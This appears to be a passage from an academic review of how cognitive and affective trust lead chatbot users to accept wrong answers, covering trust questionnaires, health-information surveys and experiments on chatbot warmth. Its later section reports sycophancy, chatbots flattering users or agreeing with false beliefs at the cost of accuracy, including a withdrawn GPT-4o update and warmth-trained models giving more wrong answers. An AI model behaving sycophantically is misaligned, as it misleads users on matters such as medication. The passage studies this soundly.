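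A chatbot's help also differs from a colleague's in its motive. McAllister argued that affective trust grows when someone chooses to help without the job requiring or rewarding it, because such help is evidence of care. Ben does not have to listen to Ann's worries. A chatbot's developers design it to be helpful, and its maker may earn a subscription fee each month Tom keeps talking to it. If Tom reasoned as McAllister expected managers to, he would attribute the friendly messages to design or commercial interest and not become attached.

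Many users probably do not reason this way. Lee and See note that automation has no intentions, but that people may attribute motives to it as it takes on human characteristics such as speech. People also grow fond of nurses, whose job includes looking after them. The comparison is imperfect, because a nurse can do the job coldly and a patient may notice when one chooses not to. Prahl's *Mortal vs. Machine* leaves benevolence out of its model for comparing trust in humans and robots, and keeps ability and agreement over how to weigh trade-offs. The model avoids the question of whether a machine can be kind, but it may also leave out kindness that users think they see.

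### A track record that may mislead

In theory, cognitive trust between colleagues rests partly on their past performance. But a chatbot user may never find out which answers were wrong. If a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and the user discovers only five of the errors, it will seem 95% accurate when it is really 80% accurate. An unnecessary tablet taken on a chatbot's advice may do no visible harm, and a person who gives up a valid legal claim on such advice may never learn that it was valid.

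Even a complete record can mislead if most of it concerns easy questions. A chatbot that correctly answers 98 of 100 easy questions and 12 of 20 hard ones is right about 92% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time on the hard ones. In studies of automated plants that Lee and See review, a fault in one controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Those operators could see which controller had failed, whereas a chatbot answers questions about headache tablets and warfarin in the same window, often with the same apparent confidence.

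The record may also come from a different system, because a company can replace the underlying model and keep the product's name. Colleagues change too, but rarely so suddenly. If the new model is more accurate, users who rely on the old record will trust it too little.

Users can still form beliefs about reliability from reputation, the company's name or how convincing an answer sounds. Lee and See mention an experiment in which gossip that understated how often alarms were false offset people's tendency to respond slowly. The checking prediction concerns the strength of such beliefs, whatever their source. But the poor record gives us less reason to expect cognitive trust to correct itself, because Maria's trust can fall with the chatbot's accuracy only if she learns of its mistakes.

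Some of these users' trust may be closer to what Lewis and Weigert call system trust, which people place in money, the law or a company's warranty. It involves little emotional bond and rests on the appearance that everything is in order. Someone may trust a neatly formatted answer from a well-known product as they trust a bank statement, without having examined the product's record or feeling any affection for it. This could count as cognitive trust under McAllister's two scores, but a scandal about the company might weaken it more than a list of wrong answers would.

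### When one reply conveys both care and competence

A worker may learn about a colleague's competence from his reports and about his kindness over lunch, but a chatbot user gets both impressions from the same text. A reply that opens with sympathy, refers back to the user's daughter and then fluently explains a drug interaction may raise cognitive and affective trust at once. It will then be hard to tell which kind led the user to accept the answer.

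Researchers can separate cognitive from affective trust by writing warm replies that are wrong and curt replies that are right, which is easier than finding human colleagues who differ only in these respects. Model replacements offer another test. If a company changed a chatbot's manner but not its accuracy, attached users should be upset, but their opinion of its competence should stay much the same. If accuracy fell and the manner stayed the same, cognitive trust should fall among users who notice the errors, and the persistence prediction implies that affective trust should fall less. If both kinds of trust moved together in both cases, there would be little reason to measure them separately.

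### Explanations that need neither kind of trust

People may also accept wrong answers because they have little time, knowledge or energy, or because they cannot afford anyone better to ask. Any of these could stop Maria from checking the answer to her tax question, even if her trust stayed the same. Her expected saving from checking is the £400 penalty multiplied by her estimate of the chance of an error and by the chance that checking would reveal it.

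| Maria's situation | Chance of error, in her view | Chance that checking reveals it | Expected saving | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 5% | 100% | £20 | £6 | Yes |
| More cognitive trust | 1% | 100% | £4 | £6 | No |
| Cannot follow the tax rules | 5% | 20% | £4 | £6 | No |
| Urgent work to finish | 5% | 100% | £20 | £30 | No |
| Too tired to read guidance | 5% | 100% | £20 | £25 | No |
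| Only an accountant can tell her | 5% | 100% | £20 | £150 | No |

Only one of the five changes involves trust, yet Maria skips the check in all five. Lewicki and colleagues make a related point about experimental games in which researchers treat cooperation as a measure of trust. Players may cooperate less because they are bored or have made a mistake, so a change in their behaviour does not reliably show a change in trust.

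Research on automation gives some support to these rival explanations. Lee and See report that people whose only task was to monitor an automated system detected almost all of its failures, but that people with several other tasks missed more of them when the system was highly reliable. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern. Knowledge also matters. When a car navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it and relied on it less than drivers in an unfamiliar one, who were less confident of finding their own way. A patient who knows nothing about drug interactions is in a similar position to the drivers in the unfamiliar city.

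Removing an obstacle to checking may not reveal why someone hadn't checked. If Maria could ask a tax adviser for free and without effort, asking would be worthwhile in every row of the table, even the one where she has more trust. A better test would give people the same time, knowledge and alternatives, and compare those with different levels of trust. If trust then made no difference to how many wrong answers they accepted, those practical constraints would be the better explanation.

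Trust and practical constraints can also reinforce each other. Lee and See describe a loop in which people who rely on a system see it work, trust it more, and so rely on it again. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may begin asking a chatbot about an eviction because she has nobody else to ask. If she notices no mistakes, she may start to think it competent, and after weeks of sympathetic replies she may grow fond of it. A survey would then find high trust and high reliance, although the lack of a lawyer had led to both.

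## Questionnaires: whether users' trust in chatbots divides in two

Researchers can find out which kind of trust, cognitive or affective, leads chatbot users to accept wrong answers only if they can measure the two separately. They usually test this with factor analysis, which examines how responses to different questions rise and fall together across many respondents. One underlying score is enough if it accounts for nearly all of these correlations, but two scores describe the responses better if the correlations are much stronger within two groups of questions than between them.

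### The Trust-In-LLMs Index

In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) adapted McAllister's ideas to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They surveyed 1,000 people in the US between May and August 2024 and analysed the answers of the 521 who had ever used an LLM. They looked for clusters among 260 of these users, then checked the result on the other 261.

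Their questionnaire, the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI), began with eight statements, four for each kind of trust. The table shows how strongly each statement was associated with each cluster in the first group of users. A dash marks a figure below .3, which De Duro and colleagues disregarded. "Hallucinations" are false statements that an LLM presents as fact.

| Statement (shortened) | Closeness | Reliance |
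|---|---|---|
| Would feel dismay if interactions with an LLM stopped | .88 | – |
| Invests plenty of time in improving prompts | .86 | – |
| LLMs respond constructively and caringly to wellbeing concerns | .86 | – |
| Feels at ease and shares ideas freely | .50 | .33 |
| LLMs are mostly competent and precise, without hallucinations | .40 | .43 |
| Trusts LLMs' results overall, but always has the last word | – | .76 |
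| LLMs will not make one's job harder by careless work | – | .69 |
| Trusts LLMs more than other people | .34 | .51 |

De Duro and colleagues dropped the statements about ease and hallucinations because each was associated with both clusters. They named the two remaining groups of three statements "closeness with LLMs", which they interpreted as affective trust, and "reliance on LLMs", which they interpreted as cognitive trust. Despite its name, the reliance score measures an attitude, and the researchers did not observe whether these users acted on an answer.

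The two-factor model fitted the second group well (a comparative fit index of .995, where 1 is perfect), but the two factors correlated at .94. The equivalent workplace correlations, also corrected for measurement error, were .69 for co-workers and .77 for leaders. De Duro and colleagues had earlier cited a correlation below .85 as a reason to keep both factors, and .94 is well above that limit. Two of the four criteria they used to choose the number of factors also favoured a single factor. They chose two factors partly on the basis of earlier theory.

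McAllister tested whether his model fitted worse with the correlation between its two factors fixed at 1. De Duro and colleagues report no such comparison for their second group, and with a correlation of .94, a single factor might have fitted almost as well. As evidence that the factors differ, they note that only reliance correlated with cognitive flexibility, but that correlation was just .07. The two scores correlated equally with extraversion (.16) and with signs of depression (−.12).

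Some of the statements also fit their labels poorly. Spending hours on prompts counts as closeness, even though a programmer may do it only to get better code. Agreeing with a statement about insisting on the last word raises the reliance score, although this sounds like something a careful checker would do. De Duro and colleagues suspect that many people responded only to the statement's opening words, which are about trusting the results.

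Strong attachment seems to have been uncommon among these users. On a five-point scale, only 15% chose one of the top two points for feeling dismay, and 17% did so for expecting a caring response.

### Hallucinations and track records

De Duro and colleagues conclude that experiencing misleading output is not central to cognitive trust in LLMs. They base this on the questionnaire's statement about hallucinations, which they call redundant because the other reliance statements already contain the same information. They add that this does not necessarily mean users trust LLMs regardless of hallucinations.

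Redundancy may not be the explanation. A separate check had found no redundant statements, and the hallucination statement was associated with closeness about as strongly as with reliance. Users who thought LLMs were accurate apparently also tended to feel close to them.

If users' cognitive trust in chatbots were based on a track record, a statement about accuracy should have been at the centre of the cognitive cluster. It was not, so a high reliance score is poor evidence that a user has a record like Maria's to go on. A user could get the same score after reading a dozen fluent answers as after checking a hundred.

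The result is still only weak evidence that users ignore the record. The statement measures a user's opinion of LLMs in general, not the number of errors the user has found, and someone who has never noticed an error could honestly agree with it.

### A scale made of adjectives

Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, asked people to rate an assistant on scales between opposite adjectives, such as "incompetent" and "competent" or "apathetic" and "empathetic". They took the adjectives from five earlier accounts of trust, including McAllister's. In the first study, 151 people read short descriptions of human and AI assistants and rated them on 33 pairs. Shang and colleagues kept 27 pairs, 18 for cognitive trust and nine for affective trust. The two factors correlated at .78, almost the same as the .77 between TILLMI's two factors in the comparable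 analysis, which De Duro and colleagues used to look for clusters in their first group. Neither score differed between high-stakes scenarios, such as medical diagnosis, and low-stakes ones, such as fitness training.

The six pairs they removed included "malicious–benevolent", "harmful–well-intentioned" and "insincere–sincere", which did not belong clearly to either cluster. This is awkward because believing that someone means well is close to the core of affective trust as McAllister described it.

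Shang and colleagues then tested the scale on conversations written with ChatGPT. In a preliminary study, 44 people compared two assistants' replies to a user who felt lonely. The warmer assistant scored 0.95 points higher on the seven-point affective scale, but also 0.80 points higher on the cognitive one. The higher cognitive score may be a halo effect, or participants may reasonably have considered sympathy part of a competent answer to someone lonely.

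In the main experiment, 168 people read one conversation about a Wi-Fi problem and one about a personal conflict. The replies were designed to inspire high or low cognitive trust and, independently, high or low affective trust. Participants then rated their overall trust from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated increase in this rating compared with replies designed to inspire low trust of both kinds.

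| | Low affective | High affective |
|---|---|---|
| Low cognitive | 0 | +1.68 |
| High cognitive | +2.73 | +2.68 |

A caring manner raised ratings by well over a point when the replies gave little reason for cognitive trust, but had no effect when they gave plenty. If behaviour followed the same pattern, warmth would cause the most overreliance on the chatbots that least deserve trust. However, participants were reading someone else's conversation and did not have to act on an answer.

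Warmth mattered most where there was little cognitive trust to build on. This seems to count against the view that affective trust builds on cognitive trust, though Shang and colleagues think the result agrees with it. The interaction also disappeared when they used participants' own ratings of the assistant instead of the version each participant had read. Warmth may therefore have worked partly by making the weaker replies seem more competent.

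### Whether the affective items measure feelings

Legood and colleagues objected that McAllister's affective statements mostly record beliefs about a relationship. The objection applies even more strongly to the adjectives, because a person can describe a chatbot's manner as "patient" or "empathetic" without feeling anything for it. Tom and a stranger reading over his shoulder might give his chatbot identical ratings, although only Tom would miss it. The nine affective pairs therefore measure perceived warmth better than they measure a bond.

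TILLMI measures affective trust slightly better because it includes a statement about dismay. McAllister's similar statement about loss was the one that most of Legood and colleagues' specialists agreed was affective. But an accountant may feel dismay when a chatbot fails the day before a tax deadline, just as she would if her spreadsheet program crashed. TILLMI's statement about a caring response has the same weakness as McAllister's version.

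Beliefs about care may still influence behaviour. But a high affective score on either scale does not show that a user is attached to the chatbot, so a weak link between that score and overreliance would not rule out an effect of attachment.

### Expertise, human-likeness and feelings

For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science, to learn which beliefs about the chatbot go with trusting it. Students who rated ChatGPT's expertise highly tended to trust it more (a correlation of .55). How human-like they found it was not significantly correlated with trust (.14). One of the four students interviewed said that "any attempt that it makes to be human-like makes me distrust it".

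The students trusted ChatGPT least for supplying references, rating it 2.19 out of 5. Yet this rating had the strongest correlation with overall trust (.31), which Bouyzourn and Birch attribute to students mistaking confident output for accurate output. The correlations for problem-solving (.24) and gathering information (.23) were not much lower, so it is safer to conclude that overall trust correlated with confidence in ChatGPT on factual and demanding tasks. Another interviewee had trusted ChatGPT to gather information until he looked up its references and found that they did not exist.

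Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, compared people's beliefs about ChatGPT with their behaviour. They gave 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. In a separate task, participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for ten mental states related to intelligence, such as reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear.

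Participants who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often, and those who attributed more feelings to it took its advice slightly less often. For each extra ten points of intelligence (out of 100) that someone attributed to ChatGPT, they were about three percentage points more likely to switch to its answer, if they thought it had hardly any feelings.

When ChatGPT's supposed choice conflicted with their own, participants switched 58% of the time. A rough estimate from the averages Colombatto and colleagues report is that participants switched about 57% of the time when that meant giving up a right answer for a wrong one, and about 60% of the time when it meant giving up a wrong answer for a right one. Like User C, they could barely tell good advice from bad. Someone who switched more often because they thought ChatGPT was intelligent would therefore probably have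 accepted more wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones.

Participants' reported trust did not always match their behavior. Those who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of .25), but were no more likely to take it. Reported trust in its advice on the countries task matched behavior more closely, correlating at .58 with taking the advice. That correlation may overstate how well the questionnaire predicts behavior, because participants answered this question at the end and could have been describing what they had just done.

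Believing that a chatbot has feelings is also different from being attached to it. The experiment included some frequent users of social AI applications such as Replika, who may be more like Tom, and they took less advice than others. But the advice supposedly came from ChatGPT, not their usual companion, and it was about population figures, a subject on which a friend's care matters little. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that perceived emotions might matter more for advice about relationships or mental health.

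### What people report doing with health answers

In May 2024, Yun and Bickmore (*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, 2025) asked 297 people in several countries where they had looked for health information in the past year, and whether they had cross-checked or followed it. Only 63 had used LLM chatbots for this.

| Source | Users | Cross-checked | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
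| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| LLM chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |

The chatbot percentages represent 12 people who checked and 30 who followed the advice. They correspond to 62 answers, so one person probably skipped the questions. With so few people, the true rates could plausibly be 11% to 31% for checking and 36% to 61% for following.

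Only 12 users cross-checked the chatbot's advice, so at least 18 of the 30 who followed it did so without checking. At least 20 users neither checked the advice nor followed it. Some people may not check because they never intend to act on the answer, so a low rate of checking does not by itself indicate high trust.

The median rating for trustworthiness was 4 out of 5 for every source, so differences in trust do not explain why people checked chatbot answers less than search-engine results. What people looked up may matter more, since 51% of search-engine users had looked up medication, compared with 27% of chatbot users.

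The survey weakly supports the prediction about checking. People with a more positive attitude to AI checked slightly less (a correlation of −.13) and followed advice slightly more (.13). Yun and Bickmore describe the correlation with checking as positive in their discussion, but it is negative in their table. Both correlations cover all of a person's sources, including search engines, and attitude to AI is only a rough substitute for cognitive trust in a chatbot.

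More recent polls have larger samples but less detail about behaviour. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In the survey, 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and 15% of all adults use them to help decide whether to see a doctor, where a wrong answer could delay treatment. Among those who use chatbots for health, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful and 48% find it somewhat helpful. The published results do not include how many check the information or follow it.

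Many people evidently find chatbots helpful enough to consult without having much cognitive trust in them. According to Healthcare Dive, only 18% of users in an earlier Pew survey rated chatbots' health information extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found the tools very convenient. *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (The Star, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health information, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. People's reasons for using chatbots may be practical, as 28% of adults in the June survey use them to get health information quickly and 22% because it costs little or nothing.

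Consulting a chatbot is also only the first step towards relying on it. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports KFF's finding that about 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health did not consult a doctor or other professional afterwards. Some may have checked elsewhere, and others may have asked about something too minor to need a doctor.

The polls also bear on the disclosure prediction. In the June survey, 29% of those who use chatbots for health said they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, and 26% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable. KFF found that 41% of those who use AI for health information had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results, and that 65% of people who had shared such information worried about its privacy, so discomfort does not always stop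 people from sharing. Someone who uploads a blood test may simply want it explained, so this kind of disclosure is weak evidence of affective trust.

### Limits of the surveys

None of the health surveys recorded whether the chatbots' answers were right. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, the people who followed a chatbot's advice may have received good advice about sleep, and those who ignored it may have dismissed a correct warning. The 48% figure is therefore compatible with any overreliance rate from 0% to 100%. It also dates from 2024, and newer chatbots may make fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to notice.

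All of these studies surveyed people only once, so they cannot test whether affective trust comes after cognitive trust or survives an error. They also leave cause and effect unclear. Frequent users in Edinburgh trusted ChatGPT more than infrequent users did (3.43 versus 2.85 out of 5), but good experiences may have raised their trust, or trust may have led them to use it more.

Self-report is especially unreliable for telling the two kinds of trust apart, because people may not know why they trust something. If Tom's fondness for his chatbot has convinced him that it knows about medicines, he will sincerely report high cognitive trust, as Maria does.

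## Experiments that make the chatbot warmer

A survey cannot establish whether friendly messages made Tom trust his chatbot or whether he was already inclined to trust it. Researchers can test this by giving some people a warm chatbot and others a neutral one, while keeping the content of their answers the same. If people with the warm chatbot accept more wrong answers, the warmth is the likely cause. However, these experiments test affective trust only if warm text creates a bond.

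### Warmth and wrong answers

For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Next to each question, a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 had already proposed an answer. It was right three times and wrong three times. For the mirror question, it proposed bottlenose dolphins, the correct answer, to some participants and Asian elephants to others.

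The researchers assigned each participant a warm or a neutral version of the chatbot. The warm version rewrote the neutral version's answers, keeping the facts the same but starting each answer with "Amazing question!", adding emojis and ending with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or use any other source.

Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement (coefficient = 0.72, p = .030). According to the statistical model, a typical participant would accept about 35% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers and 53% of the warm one's. The 53% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%.

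Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne emphasise that warmth significantly increased agreement only with wrong answers, but the coefficient for right answers was almost as large (0.66, p = .057). The simplest interpretation is that warmth made people accept more answers of both kinds, rather than making them worse at spotting mistakes. The researchers had predicted more agreement in general. The best test of that prediction combines all six questions, and in that test the effect was smaller and not significant (0.47, p = .077), so the finding needs to be replicated.

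Warmth did not detectably reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong (−0.29, p = .347). This is compatible with higher overreliance because each question had four options. People who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose a different wrong one, so warmth may have moved some of them from that answer to the chatbot's.

The sample may also understate overreliance. The researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, because they doubted that these people had made an effort. Some of those excluded may instead have been very willing to accept the chatbot's answers. Most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install software to track their browsing, and those who stayed may not be typical.

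Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, used false health claims instead of trivia. Their 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Each participant sent one prompt from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the claims more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

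Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weakening of the negative machine heuristic, their term for the assumption that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotions. This change could increase either kind of trust. People who stop thinking of a chatbot as a machine might believe it is a better judge of their situation, or they might feel that it cares about them. Because every participant received false information, we do not know whether a conversational style would have increased the credibility of true claims as much.

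### Trust and checking

The tracking software in *The Decision to Verify* recorded which websites participants opened, which is better evidence of checking than people's own reports. Most participants did the same thing on every question. Of the 199, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. The chatbot's warmth made almost no difference to whether participants visited these sites, and neither did the question they were answering.

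Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit an ordinary website (−2.72, p < .001) and somewhat less likely to consult another AI source (−1.18, p = .003). They were more likely to send further messages to the same chatbot (0.99, p = .032), which is a poor way to catch its mistakes.

These results fit the prediction that more cognitive trust means less checking. But the trust scale has only four statements, which say that chatbots are reliable, are dependable, have integrity and can be trusted. It produces a single score that mostly reflects cognitive trust, so the study cannot compare cognitive and affective trust.

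A bigger problem is that participants filled in the trust scale after the task, when they had already seen three wrong answers. Those who looked everything up were more likely to notice the errors and trust chatbots less as a result, so low trust could be a consequence of checking rather than its cause. The researchers treat the score as an attitude that people brought with them, and some comments support this. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it", which sounds like a habit formed long before the experiment.

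Liao and Sundar give some support to the reverse explanation, that checking reduces trust. One version of their assistant offered no way to verify its claims, another showed a small warning icon, and two had a verification button, which was optional in one and compulsory in the other. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of the participants with the optional button used it, and they may have been suspicious already. Participants with the compulsory button had no choice, so a fall in trust among them is better evidence that checking itself reduces trust.

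Checking did not always protect people from errors or overreliance. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who visited a greater number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. The researchers had deliberately written questions that confuse search engines, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading answer in the search results, so a quick search could easily turn up a page that agreed with the chatbot. The researchers suspect that many participants stopped looking once they found one.

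The strongest predictor of agreement was how difficult participants thought a question was for the chatbot. Those who thought it harder were less likely to accept the answer, whether it was wrong (coefficient −1.87) or right (−1.55). This is a belief about competence at a specific task, so it is closer to McAllister's idea of cognitive trust than a general opinion of chatbots is. But participants gave the rating after answering the question, and someone who had just rejected the chatbot's answer might justify that decision by calling the question difficult. The coefficients also suggest that these doubts did little to help participants distinguish wrong answers from right ones, since they reduced acceptance of both by similar amounts.

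### Advice with no right answer

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, measured cognitive and affective trust separately. They asked 407 people in the UK to imagine Harborview, a city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget both before and after talking to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

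All participants received the same arguments. The warm assistant praised their questions and used emojis, while the neutral one did neither. Half the participants also received explanations that referred to their work, studies or hobbies. A nurse, for example, might read an analogy between flood barriers and infection control.

Between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version of the assistant. Warmth did not detectably change their decisions (β = −.042, p = .607). Participants seemed willing to follow the assistant whether or not it was warm.

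However, the budget decision had no correct answer, so participants who changed sides rather than sticking with the experts had not accepted a wrong one. The experiment therefore measures reliance but cannot show whether warmth affects overreliance.

The trust questionnaire, adapted from Komiak and Benbasat's study of shopping programs, measured trust in the assistant's competence and emotional trust separately. Only competence trust predicted reliance (β = .209, p = .040). This is the most direct evidence so far that cognitive trust matters more than affective trust when people follow a chatbot's advice, but it is weak. The result is only just significant, and participants rated their trust after deciding, so some may have judged the assistant competent because they had just followed its advice. The two scores were also strongly correlated (about .77, or 60% shared variance), which makes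 their separate effects hard to estimate. The emotional trust score may also reflect little more than comfort, as with the shopping programs.

Yazan and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in the experts, from 0 to 100. Warmth alone and the references to participants' backgrounds alone each made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, but an assistant with both features was about as persuasive as one with neither. Participants with more competence trust moved further from the experts (β = .196), while those with more emotional trust moved less (β = −.200). These nearly equal and opposite effects could mean that emotional trust protects people from persuasion, or they could be an artefact of how much the two trust scores overlap.

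Decisions depended on self-reported knowledge of AI as well as trust. Participants who said they knew more about AI thought the assistant less competent but were more likely to follow it (β = .176, p = .008). They may have found its arguments good enough anyway, or overrated their own ability to judge them.

Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, based their experiment on McAllister's distinction, treating humanlike language as an affective influence on trust and information about reliability as a cognitive one. Their 606 participants watched a two-minute video in which a first responder asked a chatbot about a fire in a building. The paper does not name a model behind the chatbot, which wrote in either a humanlike or a machine-like style. Some viewers learned nothing about its reliability, some learned that it was about 75% correct, and some learned this and also saw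 colours marking which statements were more and less certain.

Neither the language nor the information about reliability significantly affected trust. The humanlike chatbot's average score was never more than 0.04 points (out of 7) above the machine-like chatbot's. Viewers who found the chatbot more intelligent trusted it more (β = .56), which again suggests that beliefs about competence matter. The chatbot's style also did not affect how likely participants said they would be to send a team into the building. As in the Harborview study, no choice counted as right or wrong, so the study could not measure overreliance.

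The humanlike style may have been too subtle to have an effect. Viewers rated the humanlike version 3.09 out of 5 for humanlikeness and the machine-like version 2.86. They were also watching someone else's conversation, so the chatbot's friendliness was not aimed at them.

### When the chatbot agrees with the user

A friendly chatbot may also agree with its users too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy when it comes at the expense of the truth. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable".

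Agreement can increase cognitive trust even if the chatbot's tone is cold. Suppose a user is 90% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question and thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). She should raise her estimate that it is good from 50% to 60% if it agrees with her, and lower it to 25% if it disagrees. After it agreed on five such questions, her estimate would be 88%. This reasoning is sound only if the chatbot answers independently of her. If it always agreed with her, she would reach the same 88% whatever its real accuracy, and would think she had a track record to rely on.

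*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern in discussions of people's opinions. Participants rated their trust in a chatbot with an "objective" persona at 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the baseline chatbot, which was already fairly sycophantic. Participants' confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot and 3.6% of those with the baseline. None of the other personas earned more trust than the baseline, so more agreement may have little effect once a chatbot is agreeable enough.

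If people trust a sycophantic chatbot more than a less sycophantic one, either its agreement or its flattery could be responsible. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as 2.17 standard deviations more uncritical in their agreement and 1.85 standard deviations more obsequious.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tests agreement and humanlike style separately in chatbot replies about conflicts between people. The table shows how much each raised trust compared with a chatbot that neither agreed nor sounded human. Performance trust is close to cognitive trust. Moral trust is probably closer to a belief in someone's integrity than to an emotional bond.

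| | Performance trust | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike style only | +0.22 | +0.44 |
| Agreement only | +0.44 | +0.55 |
| Both | +0.31 | +0.45 |

Agreement alone raised both moral trust and trust in the chatbot's competence. Humanlike style alone significantly raised only moral trust, and adding it to agreement did not increase either kind further. Agreement also left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. A machine-like chatbot that tells people what they want to hear can therefore gain more of both kinds of trust without seeming like a friend.

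Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separately varied a chatbot's praise and agreement in conversations about self-driving cars. One version might tell a worried participant that safety was a very thoughtful concern and then adopt the participant's view, while another might calmly list benefits and risks. Among the 224 participants, agreement increased trust when the chatbot's tone was neutral but reduced it when the chatbot also gave compliments.

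Sun and Wang found that the combination seemed less authentic, and they suggest that people suspect a motive when they see several pleasing signals at once. McAllister similarly noted that people may take kindness for flattery when they have no other reason to trust someone. Sun and Wang's finding also implies that a gushing chatbot may be less dangerous than one that quietly takes the user's side, because gushing makes people suspicious.

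Both experiments concerned opinions or personal conflicts, so neither measured how many false statements people accepted. The participants who trusted an agreeable chatbot about a quarrel with a friend might still check what it told them about a drug.

### When warmth makes the answers worse

The experiments that compare a warm chatbot with a neutral one keep the content of the answers the same, but in practice, making a chatbot warmer may also change what it tells people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, using five models released in 2024: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5.

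Researchers instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while preserving the meaning and facts. They then trained language models further on the rewritten replies and tested each one on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on the medical questions.

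The difference grew to 11 points when the question included a false belief, as when a user asks for the capital of France and adds that it is probably London. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Expressions of closeness to the model had no significant effect. If the same holds for Tom's chatbot, its answers about medicines might get worse when he tells it he is sad, but his fondness for it would not make them worse.

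Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth was responsible rather than the further training itself. All the warm models except the smallest Llama did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had weaker and less consistent effects.

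Newer models may have less of this weakness, since developers can train for accuracy and warmth together. But small companies that build companion chatbots may well use methods like this study's.

The study had no human participants, so it does not show that anyone accepted the extra errors. Still, more errors can reach users even if their trust stays the same. The table gives a hypothetical example in which users accept 90% of the wrong answers that confirm what they already think and 50% of other wrong answers.

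| | Original model | Warm model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (of 100) | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong answers that confirm the user's view | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, accepted | 9 | 18 |
| Other wrong answers accepted | 5 | 5 |
| All wrong answers accepted | 14 | 23 |
| Overreliance rate | 14/20 = 70% | 23/30 = 77% |

The users in this example do not trust the warm model any more than the original, but they accept nine more wrong answers. Most of the increase comes from the larger number of errors. The overreliance rate also rises above 70%, because all ten extra errors match what the user already believed, which gives people less reason to question them. The rate would have stayed at 70% if the extra errors had been of the same kinds as before.

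A questionnaire about trust would not detect any of this, and some measures of overreliance would miss it too. A study that counts only the cases in which a chatbot talked someone out of a correct view would leave out a user who was already wrong and whom the chatbot only encouraged. That user may still take the wrong tablet, and might have looked it up if the chatbot had disagreed.

### Why the results differ

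Four of the experiments varied the chatbot's manner but not how much it agreed with the user. Warmth or a conversational style had an effect in the two experiments that included false answers, but not in the two where there was no correct answer.

| | What participants judged | False answers? | Effect of a warmer or more humanlike style |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Decision to Verify* | Trivia questions | Yes, half | More agreement with false answers |
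| Liao and Sundar | Health claims | Yes, all | False claims more credible |
| Yazan and colleagues | A fictional budget | No correct answer | No detectable change in decisions |
| Kellij and Kerstholt | A fictional emergency | No correct answer | No detectable change in trust or intended action |

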